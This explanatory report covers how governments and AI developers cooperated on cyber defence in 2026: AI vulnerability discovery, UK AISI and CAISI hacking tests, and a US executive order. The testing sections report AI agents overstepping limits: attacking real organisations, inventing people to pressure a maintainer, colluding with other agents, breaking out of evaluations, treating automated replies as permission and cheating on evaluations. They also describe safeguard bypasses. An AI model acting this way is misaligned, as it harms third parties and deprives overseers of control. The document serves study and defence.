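# How governments and AI developers cooperate on cyber defence: testing, procurement, model security and vulnerability disclosure

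## Why do governments and AI developers need each other for cyber defence?

Cyber defence means keeping intruders out of computers and the services that run on them, from hospital records to power grids. AI developers became important to it in 2026 because the most capable general AI models, known as frontier models, could by then find flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them faster than people could fix them. A small number of companies, most of them American, build these models and learn what a new one can do long before the public does. Governments know more than any company about who is attacking whom, run networks that few outsiders may enter, and can order at least some organisations to repair their systems. Officials and developers have therefore created policy tools, many of them new in 2026, to combine their knowledge, access and powers.

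### From discovery to repair

A vulnerability ("flaw" for short) is a weakness in software or hardware that lets someone do what its owner did not permit. One example remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and is known for being hard to break into. In 1998 its programmers added a feature that lets one computer tell another which pieces of a transmission have arrived. Their code checked one end of the range of numbers in such a message but not the other. The omission was harmless by itself, but combined with a second mistake later in the code, it let anyone who could connect to the machine crash it remotely, as often as they liked.

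Early in 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had an unreleased model called Claude Mythos Preview search OpenBSD's code, and the model found the flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's account. The flaw was then a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to attack a system, and many flaws never yield a useful one. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old mistake in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to handle video, but Anthropic's researchers thought an attacker would struggle to use it to do much more than crash the program.

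Anthropic told OpenBSD's maintainers, and they wrote a patch, which is a change to the code that removes the flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and publishes only once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. Anthropic's deadline is 90 days, with a possible 45-day extension. Flaws that become public usually also get a CVE record, a numbered public entry for a single vulnerability, so that a hospital, a software firm and a government agency can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

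A patch protects a machine only once it is installed, and in the meantime it gives attackers a strong hint about where to look for the flaw. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could build exploits for flaws at this stage, which specialists call N-days. A review by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named poor patching and the use of unsupported software as significant causes of break-ins, according to *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, a NASCUS bulletin for American credit unions. CISA gives private companies, such as water utilities, advice on patching, but it can set deadlines for federal agencies. Under one of its directives, the news site Forkast reports, agencies have 3, 14 or 60 days to fix a flaw, depending on the risk, and CISA sets specific dates for particular CVE numbers.

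Sometimes the patch is also wrong. In November 2026, a security firm found that the patch for a serious flaw in PHP, the language used by a large share of websites, fixed only part of the problem (Hackaday, 2026).

### How a model searches code

Carlini and colleagues put a copy of the program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and prompted the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model looked for likely mistakes in the code and ran the program to test them, repeating this as needed. It ended with either nothing or a report and a demonstration that the flaw was real. To avoid hundreds of duplicate findings, the researchers gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain interesting flaws, such as code that handles raw data from the internet. A final copy judged whether each report was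 genuine and worth attention.

Language models are prone to plausible inventions, but a wrong guess about code does little harm if running the program shows whether the guess was right. For errors in how a program handles memory, engineers have tools that check this almost perfectly. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that an earlier model had found in the Firefox browser, all 112 were real. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because they can be checked this way. Models may not be as accurate on flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a wrong rule about who may open a file.

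Security researchers have long used "fuzzing", an automated search in which they feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzing finds only the flaws that those inputs happen to trigger. The FFmpeg mistake mattered only when a video frame was split into an extremely large number of parts, and automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without encountering such a frame. A model can instead analyse the code and detect that a counter may outgrow the space set aside for it.

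Both small software firms and criminal gangs can afford to search for flaws this way. A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost Anthropic under $20,000 and found the 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed.

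The gang then needs only one flaw that works, while the firm has to check every finding, repair it without breaking something else, and get the repair onto every customer's machine. Royal Hansen, Google's head of security engineering, called the general problem the "Defender's Dilemma" and told Congress that AI could reverse it (*Testimony of Royal Hansen*, 2025). He cited a Google system that had found a zero-day which attackers were about to use, and another that writes repairs. Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, as they did with fuzzing, but think attackers may gain in the short term. Google and Carlini's employer both sell these tools, which is a reason for some caution about their predictions that defenders will benefit.

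Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that being small or obscure stops protecting an organisation when attackers have AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they spent their time on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only crude automated scanning. Computing power is cheap by comparison, so an attacker with agents can search the forgotten web pages and home-made software of organisations that no skilled human would have bothered with. These organisations are often the slowest to patch.

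### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders instead of releasing it generally. The model improved most over earlier ones at exploiting flaws. Given a set of flaws already found in Firefox's code, the previous Claude model produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

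When Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found "thousands" of flaws, over 99% of them had no patch, so the company could not describe them and outsiders could not check them. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports, which will let it prove later that it had them in April. It also hired security contractors to review findings by hand. In 198 reports, the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time, and to within one level 98% of the time. The larger totals for severe flaws assume that the remaining findings are as good as those 198. According to a later update from Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing the model. The claim about discovery looks sound on this evidence, but finding flaws is different from breaking into a guarded network. Help Net Security's *Testing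 reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports on April tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing AI models. The institute found Mythos Preview stronger than its predecessors but still unable to attack well-protected networks reliably on its own.

UK AISI also has the best public measure of the trend. It estimates how long each of a set of hacking tasks would take a human expert, then works out the length of task at which a given model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the length by 8 and the faster one by about 34. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well past both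 trends, and in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* the institute declined to say whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure how good those models are. Just over a third of the task times come from timing people, and the rest are experts' guesses. UK AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task to keep results comparable over the years, which makes every model look weaker than it is. But the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is removed from the data. The tasks also don't include an opponent, and even the institute's more realistic exercise, a simulated attack on a company network, had no one defending the network.

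In the summer OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reached a threshold of its own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, classified its coming model GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first model to which the company had given that label. Under OpenAI's internal rules a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems, with no human help;
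- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, from start to finish, when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's published evidence mainly concerns the first. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a well-protected operating system. These results are impressive, but they cover only two systems, and the definition requires "many". Outsiders must take the company's word for the rest. The label did have consequences for OpenAI, however. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities, which it would be unlikely to do for a model it considered ordinary.

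By the end of the year, attackers were using AI agents too. On 30 November CISA issued an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), about software such as ARTEX and Cairn that uses language models to automate stages of an attack. CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents of this kind at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. MeriTalk noted that the agency gave no count and named no victims. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI had warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill attack several targets at once. It also reports that Canadian officials had seen cases in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. Greig lists many breaches at federal departments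 that autumn, most of which are not evidence about attackers' use of AI. For a breach at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, however, Hackaday relays a report that investigators believe the intruders used ARTEX.

CISA wrote in its alert that the new tools change only the speed of attacks and the number of targets, not the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they exploit. There may be exceptions (Greig mentions an Amazon report that Chinese hackers used Cairn to discover a zero-day), but by CISA's account the attacks of autumn 2026 mostly exploited familiar weaknesses. So there were two problems that year. AI developers were finding new flaws faster than maintainers could fix them, and attackers were exploiting old flaws faster than system owners could close them. AI developers can help a good deal with the first problem but much less with the second.

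### What each side has, and what it lacks

Developers have the models and the computing power to run thousands of searches at once. They also find out early what new models might be able to do. OpenAI's staff concluded on the evening of 6 August that they could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and the company published this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Until then, a government could have known only if OpenAI had told it.

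Developers can also detect some attacks that use their models. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified alongside Hansen in December 2025 about an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group deceived Claude into doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the work of attacking about 30 organisations, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic noticed within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, closed the accounts and notified the victims and the authorities. It could see the attacks because the group was using its service. If the group had run a model on its own computers, Anthropic would have seen nothing, as Graham said when he argued for export controls on AI chips.

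Developers cannot see which flaws a foreign intelligence service is already using, or how a military network would stand up to a new model. Governments have that intelligence and those classified networks. They also have legal powers over some of the organisations that need to patch, and standing links to the companies that run power, water and banking. Graham told Congress that the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy have "unique expertise" in judging how adversaries could exploit a model, and he asked for better channels for AI developers and the government to share threat intelligence. Companies also worry about the legal consequences of sharing what they know. A 2015 US law gives them some protection from liability, but Representative Shri Thanedar warned at the same hearing that the law would expire the following month (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum,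 AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

"Government" here means several bodies with different jobs:

- **CISA** defends civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure.
- **The National Security Agency (NSA)** protects national security systems and spies on foreign ones, which gives it two different uses for an unpatched flaw.
- **The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)**, in the US Commerce Department, tests AI models, including unreleased ones whose developers volunteer them.
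- **The National Cyber Director** advises the president from within the White House and coordinates cyber policy across agencies.
- **The Treasury** works with banks and other financial firms on the security of their systems.
- **UK AISI**, founded in 2023, tests frontier models and tells the British government what they can do.
- **Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)** turns such findings into advice for businesses and public bodies, and helps them respond to serious attacks.

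The policy tools help each side get what it lacks from the other. Testing before release, sometimes in classified settings, gives governments early knowledge of what a model can do. Early access lets chosen defenders, called trusted partners, use a powerful model before everyone else. Security duties require developers to guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Governments can attach conditions to the AI they buy. Disclosure rules determine who is told about a flaw that an AI has found, and when. A clearinghouse collects such flaws and helps get them fixed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, US Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 provides for three of these tools: a classified benchmark, voluntary early access and a clearinghouse.

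## How do governments test a model's hacking ability before release?

Early access for defenders, security duties and purchasing conditions all depend on knowing what a new model can do. Developers test their own models, but they also sell them, so the American and British governments run their own tests. They do this by agreement with developers, who decide whether and when to hand over a model.

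### The agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements with the body that later became CAISI. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but the announcement doesn't list the models or give any results.

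CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security specialists from several agencies. The taskforce lets officials from across the government take part in CAISI's evaluations and comment on them. This suits hacking tests because the people who track real intruders work at agencies such as CISA and the NSA rather than at a standards institute.

UK AISI has its own voluntary agreements with developers. In April 2024, it and its US counterpart agreed to test models together, and late that year they evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it less capable at hacking than the leading American closed models. The institutes did not need early access from Moonshot, which had already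 released the model to users and was about to publish its weights.

### From handover to report

NIST says developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to hack, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who stole its weights or found a way round its refusals. UK AISI also switches off "cyber classifiers", the filters that detect and block hacking requests.

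Testers also try to bypass a model's safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI developed a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then changed them several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how effective the final version was. By then, GPT-5.5 was on general release.

The simplest test is a puzzle called "capture the flag". Testers hide a piece of text in a program or website, and the model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve it. UK AISI has 95 such narrow tasks in four grades of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The lowest grade suits someone like a data analyst, who knows computers but not much about security. The highest usually requires deep knowledge of security, and no model completed a task of that grade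 before April 2025.

A year later, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert tasks. Its report on GPT-5.5 soon afterwards gave GPT-5.5 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Mythos Preview's score differs more between the two reports than the two models' scores differ in the second, perhaps because the set of tasks had changed. I would therefore not rank the models on this score.

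Testers can also give a model a known flaw and ask for a working exploit, as Anthropic did with the Firefox flaws. This test is easy to score, but it doesn't measure whether the model can find the flaw itself, and the model may have read about an old flaw during training.

Real attackers have to string many such steps together. UK AISI first adapted public puzzles, but these were too simple and took little account of the monitoring that a real network would have (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). The institute now builds its own simulated networks, called cyber ranges, with several operating systems and a realistic layout.

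Testers limit the number of attempts and tokens for every task. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its easier puzzles, up to 50 million on harder ones and up to 100 million on a range. These limits lower scores, because Mythos Preview was still making progress on the ranges when it ran out of tokens.

The testers then report their findings to the developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case from July 2025, when CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown flaws, and at first thought other protections made both useless to an attacker. Its staff then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the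 resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

UK AISI also publishes many of its results, and people who never use the models rely on those results. The British minister Liz Kendall cited the institute's findings on Mythos in an open letter to business leaders on 15 April 2026, as Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reported. Two weeks later, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) used the findings in its advice to organisations.

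### A 32-step attack, ten times over

Those findings come from a test range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network from which the model has to steal data held in a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack of 32 steps, grouped into 9 milestones. The model surveys the network, exploits flaws, steals passwords, moves from one machine to another and takes programs apart to see how they work. It has a standard kit of hacking tools. Software condenses the earlier parts of the run's record as the model works, because the record grows so long. UK AISI estimates that a person starting from a foothold inside the network would take 20 hours to carry out the attack.

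In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. UK AISI then received a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts in the institute's first report on it and 3 of 10 in a later one.

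Going from 3 to 6 looks like a large improvement, but chance plays a big part in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 45% could easily finish three times in one batch of ten and six times in the next. One way to express the uncertainty is Wilson's 95% interval, which gives a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, and *z* is 1.96, the two ends of the interval are

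$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 of 10 and about 31% to 83% for 6 of 10. Two intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so comparing the results directly is also useful. If the two checkpoints were equally good and finished nine of twenty runs between them, chance alone would split those nine at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. So the ten-run results don't establish that the later checkpoint was better. UK AISI would have needed around 40 runs of each checkpoint to have a good chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%.

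There is some other evidence that it was better. It also solved Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier checkpoint had never finished that range. (The earlier one got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure said little about how it would handle industrial equipment.)

How much the small samples matter depends on the question. If a government wants to know whether a model can carry out such an attack at all, one success may be enough. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a success as a lower bound on what a system can do. Ten failures would prove much less, since a model with a true success rate of 10% fails ten times in a row about a third of the time. Even a success needs checking, because a model that got the answer by a shortcut may not have the skill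 the task was meant to measure. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

The difference between a 30% and a 60% success rate may also matter less to an attacker who can try repeatedly. Over five independent attempts, a model with a 30% success rate has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, and a model with a 60% rate has a 99% chance. But this assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts. On The Last Ones, nobody was monitoring for attacks, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm.

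### A harder network

UK AISI wrote in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. It then spent five months building a defended range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional research company, divided into three separately managed groups of Windows systems. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, administrators have their own workstation, and automated software protects the machines. The model starts with a connection to the network but no password, and must recover the stored form of an administrator's password in the research section.

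The designers built a route to the goal into The Last Ones. They built none into Zero Energy, and the NCSC found no complete route when it reviewed the design, according to a second-hand account in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

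The institute published the results on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut off its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. Twelve runs are enough here because the Wilson interval for 12 of 12 starts at 76%. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems they met, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

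The samples may be small because testers had little time. Diario TI reports that UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of that month. The model's median run took 15.4 hours. Cost is an unlikely reason, because the median run cost $168, so forty runs would cost about $7,000.

UK AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That is fair about budgets and tools, because more of either would probably help the models. But other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation, the systems lacked recent patches, and there was no security team. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal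 servers without breaking into the outer ones first, so the runs don't show that either model could have got in from outside. The next version of the range will test both starting points, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Peter Haigh of the NCSC wrote that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports him saying that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

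### Testing in secret

NIST's announcement says that the CAISI agreements "support testing in classified environments". This means that the agreements allow such testing, not that it will definitely happen, although Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* interpreted this as meaning that the tests will take place there.

A classified setting lets testers use material that would help attackers if it were published. Staff with security clearances can build tasks from the methods and flaws that foreign intelligence services are using, or copy the layout of a military network or the controls of a power grid. The most sensitive American judgement is whether a model passes the cyber threshold under Executive Order 14409, and that threshold is itself classified.

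Few people can do classified testing, and hardly anyone can check it. A tester needs a clearance and experience with frontier models, and many of the people with that experience work for the developers. The router mistake in Zero Energy shows why outside checks are valuable. UK AISI's own review missed it, and readers can discount the result only because the institute published what had gone wrong. If a classified test contained the same mistake, officials might misjudge a model, and outside readers could not point out the error. The developer might not be able to either, if its staff lacked the clearance to see how the test worked.

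### When tests reach real systems

Hacking tests are also risky, because testers remove a model's safeguards and tell it to break into systems. In July 2026, several models under test attacked real organisations.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve two cyber ranges. The institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm, though the institute admits that in several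 cases harm was only narrowly avoided.

Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts exaggerate the difference, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs and 1 of 35 Sol runs. These runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) says that Sol also reused an access key that another developer's agent had left in public.

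The agents were trying to solve the task, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules, which may have pushed the agents to look elsewhere. But some agents also looked elsewhere when they had everything they needed. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but did not cover how they could use the open internet. UK AISI had thought that models trained to behave well would not need a warning about this.

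Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI and other developers, told models that they were offline when they had been connected to the internet by mistake. The made-up target in one exercise shared its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real one. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations after a similar error at an outside testing environment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Meta and Google also disclosed breaches during evaluations. The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, was worse in one respect, because OpenAI's agents had broken out of an internal evaluation to carry it out. Better instructions might have prevented some of UK AISI's problems, and a network check would have caught Irregular's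 error, but only stronger containment can hold agents that try to break out.

UK AISI designed a new test based on these incidents, using a simulated internet. It ran GPT-6 Astra before release with the cyber classifiers off, and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others will install. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack on software outside the scope of the test, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. The institute then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, but Astra still occasionally carried out these attacks. It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

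The main weakness of these figures is that Astra may have recognised the simulation. In April, UK AISI reported that an agent in a sealed test environment had worked out the institute's name despite precautions. A model that recognises a simulation might attack more freely because nothing seems real, or behave better because it expects to be watched, so the rate outside a simulation could be higher or lower than 29.2%. UK AISI says only that Astra might attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

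### What testers changed

After July, UK AISI stopped giving models internet access by default on its ranges, and testers must now justify it each time. The institute also began introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run, and extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, for an independent review and began auditing its own past evaluations for similar behaviour. The Zero Energy runs had no internet access and, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, had separate monitoring of the models' actions. Removing internet access makes a test less like a real attack, but the Astra models built the tools they could not download, so the loss of realism in that case was probably small.

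OpenAI announced a review of how it works with outside testers, including who approves internet access or lowered safeguards and when a test must stop. Irregular is preparing a paper on how to contain such tests. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that models need real-time oversight and that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough".

By October the British government was also considering rules for reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the duty to report might apply only to victims, such as operators of essential services, and not to AI companies. In UK AISI's case the tester discovered the attacks, so a duty on victims alone would probably not have led to a report.

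## What does the US classified benchmark decide?

UK AISI and CAISI can report what a model did in a test, but under Executive Order 14409 the Director of the NSA decides how much hacking ability calls for special handling in the United States. The Director uses a classified benchmark, a set of tests whose contents and pass mark are secret. A model that reaches the pass mark becomes a "covered frontier model". The label has few direct effects. The model's developer may show it to the government early and choose the first outside users together with officials, but the order doesn't let anyone block a release.

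### From 90 days to 30

In the spring of 2026, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned executive order, and an early draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By May the plan was voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days with a model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that President Trump then called off the signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. He signed a revised version on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the two texts and finds two notable changes. The自government's time with a model was cut to 30 days (some in the industry had wanted 14), and the agencies must also consult the commerce secretary.

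David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the shorter window "a game changer" because companies could fit the review in with their other preparations and still release on time. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that Sacks also said the drafters meant calendar days. A month is much longer than the four days that UK AISI reportedly had with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But the Congressional Research Service warned that the review could be too short to identify some risks. Testers who find something alarming in the fourth week will also have little time to understand it.

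### Section 3, clause by clause

The order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has five sections. Section 1 sets out policy. Section 2 tells agencies to strengthen their own networks and to form the clearinghouse. Section 4 tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 5 contains standard legal terms, including one that bars anyone from suing the government to enforce the order.

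Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave three officials 60 days to act: the treasury secretary, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) through the Director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary through the Director of CISA. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology, and the commerce secretary through the Director of NIST.

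Clause (a) requires the three officials to "develop and maintain" the benchmark and set the threshold for the label. The Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science assistant, the Director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the defence department. The phrase could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model meets it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) takes it to cover both. NIST is not among those named for the determination, so its staff can advise on the design of the test but have no stated part in the verdict on a model.

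Under clause (b), the officials must design a voluntary framework that lets developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

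The text counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which can come much earlier than the public release that news reports often use as the end of the window. For Mythos Preview, which only selected defenders received in April, the government's 30 days would have fallen in March and early April. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would comply with the text.

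Clause (c) bars officials from using section 3 to require a licence, preclearance or permit. It limits only that section, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in June the administration used one of those powers, export controls, to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market.

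The label also matters in section 2, which requires CISA to make it easier for federal agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". So the benchmark identifies models that the government both worries about and wants defenders to have.

### One model's path

Suppose an American company is finishing a model called Heron. The model is closed, meaning customers will use it through the company's service and never receive the weights. In the company's own tests, Heron finds and exploits flaws in well-protected software.

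The company first decides whether to ask for a determination. But Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the label "isn't voluntary at all", because the NSA applies it through a benchmark that developers cannot see or contest. He is right about the order's text, though the NSA can hardly test Heron before release unless the company hands it over. Once Heron is on sale, the agency could test it as any other customer could. The order attaches no duty or penalty to the label, so an unwanted label would hurt the company mainly if customers or other agencies began to treat it as a warning.

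If the company does ask, the NSA needs access to Heron to find out whether it is covered. The 30-day limit applies only to covered models, and the order sets no time limit for this earlier check. A company planning a launch cannot tell from the text whether the two periods overlap. The order is also unclear about which version of Heron to send and whether its safeguards should be on. Officials have encouraged companies to share models that are as close as possible to public release, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results, since more training can change what a model can do, but it leaves less time to fix anything before partners get the model.

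Next comes the score. A threshold turns a noisy measurement into a yes or a no, and the noise matters most for models near the line. Imagine that the threshold is five successes in ten attempts at some attack. A model with a true success rate of *p* reaches it with probability

$$P(X \ge 5) = \sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

A model with a true rate of 45%, which ought to fall short, has about a 50% chance of reaching the threshold. A model with a true rate of 55%, which ought to be covered, falls below it about 26% of the time. With a hundred attempts and a threshold of fifty, these error rates fall to about 18% and 13%. The public text does not specify the number of attempts, how much computing the model may use, or whether a borderline result leads to a second test, though the classified process may well cover all three.

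Heron might then learn very little. The agencies share assessments "as appropriate", which could mean a full report, only a label or nothing. Even if they share a report, some of Heron's engineers may lack the security clearance to read it. If the engineers learn only that the model is covered, they can't repair the weakness that the testers found. The order also provides no appeal.

During the 30 days, officials from several offices examine Heron. Axios' sources said this happens in a secure environment, with limits on which employees may use the model and detailed logs of who uses it. These precautions are sensible because federal systems holding sensitive details about models could themselves become a target, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

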